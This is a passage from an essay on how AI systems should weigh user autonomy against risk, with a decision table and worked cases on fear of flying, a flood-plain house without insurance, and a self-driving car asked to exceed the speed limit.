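6. Is there time to ask? If not, the system needs a rule that people agreed on beforehand, as pilots now have for collision warnings.

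The order of the questions matters because the earlier answers limit what the later ones can justify. Accuracy doesn't give a system the right to run its user's life, so the answer to the third question can't override the answer to the first. A user who calmly repeats an instruction after hearing the facts has shown that it reflects a preference, but that preference carries little weight if following it would endanger a stranger.

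Designers still need judgement to apply these questions. Almost every risk falls partly on other people, even if only on family or taxpayers, and a designer who counted every such effect would leave users little to decide. A workable test is whether the law already lets people impose a risk of that size on each other. The table applies the questions to three users: one who is afraid to fly, one who lives on a flood plain without insurance, and one who wants a self-driving car to exceed the speed limit.

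| | Fear of flying | No flood insurance | Order to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | Mostly the user | The household, and any lender | People on the road |
| Can the mistake be undone? | The booking can, a crash can't | A policy can, an uninsured flood can't | A late arrival usually can, a death can't |
| Tested accuracy? | Long accident records | Good where flood maps are current | Good on stopping distances, less so on reading signs |
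| Useful feedback? | Very little | Very little | Misleading, as most speeding ends safely |
| Survives correct information? | Ask | Ask | Doesn't settle it |
| Time to ask? | Yes | Yes, until a storm is near | Not once someone steps out |
| Response | Inform, then book | Raise it, then follow the answer | Refuse |

### A nervous flyer, a dry house and a fast car

For the flyer, the absolute risk matters as well as the relative risk. By Gigerenzer's figures, a 300-mile drive is about 25 times as risky as a flight. But the case for intervening is weaker than that ratio suggests, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, which puts the risk of dying on the drive at roughly 3 or 4 in a million. Many sensible people accept a higher risk to run a marathon. The assistant should give both figures, because "25 times as dangerous" is accurate but would, on its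 own, leave most users with an exaggerated idea of the drive's danger.

The assistant should also look for an option that the user hasn't mentioned. A train might avoid both the fear and most of the risk. If the user is taking three children, the assistant has more reason to make sure the user understands the comparison. It should still book the car, because parents make riskier decisions for their children every week.

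In the flood case, a user who neglects the risk makes no request for the system to question. An assistant that only checks requests would therefore question a user who pays too much for insurance but miss one who has none. If an assistant manages household finances and sees that a user's house is on a flood plain without flood insurance, it should raise the subject itself.

Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 1%. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 26% (1 − 0.99^30). A household there has an 82% chance of going its first twenty years without a flood, so most of the neighbours would also say "it has never flooded here". The assistant should give the yearly and thirty-year figures together, because either one alone might push the user towards an answer.

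The user may still reasonably decline. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500 a year, and a policy might cost $700. A wealthy homeowner could reasonably go without insurance, but a family with $5,000 in the bank would be taking a serious gamble to save an average of $200 a year. The assistant can point this out, and can ask again at the next renewal because the effects of a single conversation fade, but it should not buy the policy without asking. Nor should it wait for the user to become worried, because American federal flood policies usually take effect only after 30 days. American lenders generally have to require flood insurance for mortgages in high-risk areas. This is consistent with leaving people in charge of their own risks, because the lender shares the loss if an uninsured house is ruined.

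A self-driving car should not defer to a user who wants to speed, mainly because of the risk to people outside the car. Britain's Highway Code gives typical braking distances of 14 metres at 30 miles an hour and 24 metres at 40. If a child steps out 14 metres ahead and the car brakes instantly, it stops just in time if it was travelling at 30, but hits the child at about 26 miles an hour if it was travelling at 40. Driving at 40 instead of 30 saves the passenger a minute and a half on a three-mile trip.

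If a user knows all this and still prefers to save the time, that preference is real, but the car should refuse anyway. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise place a willingness to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit outside the range of attitudes that a car may copy. The maker has its own reason to refuse, because it chose the software and would share the blame for a death.

A user who objects to the speed limit may be disputing what it is instead of asking to break it. If they report that the sign reads 60 where the car's map lists 30, they may have better information than the car, and it should check again before treating them as reckless. The limit is also not always the safest speed. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, and that driving much more slowly than everyone else is dangerous. A designer could let the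 car drive closer to the speed of surrounding traffic on a fast road, if regulators agreed and tests confirmed that this reduced crashes. The designer would make that decision in advance, using evidence about everyone's safety, and an impatient passenger's order shouldn't affect it.
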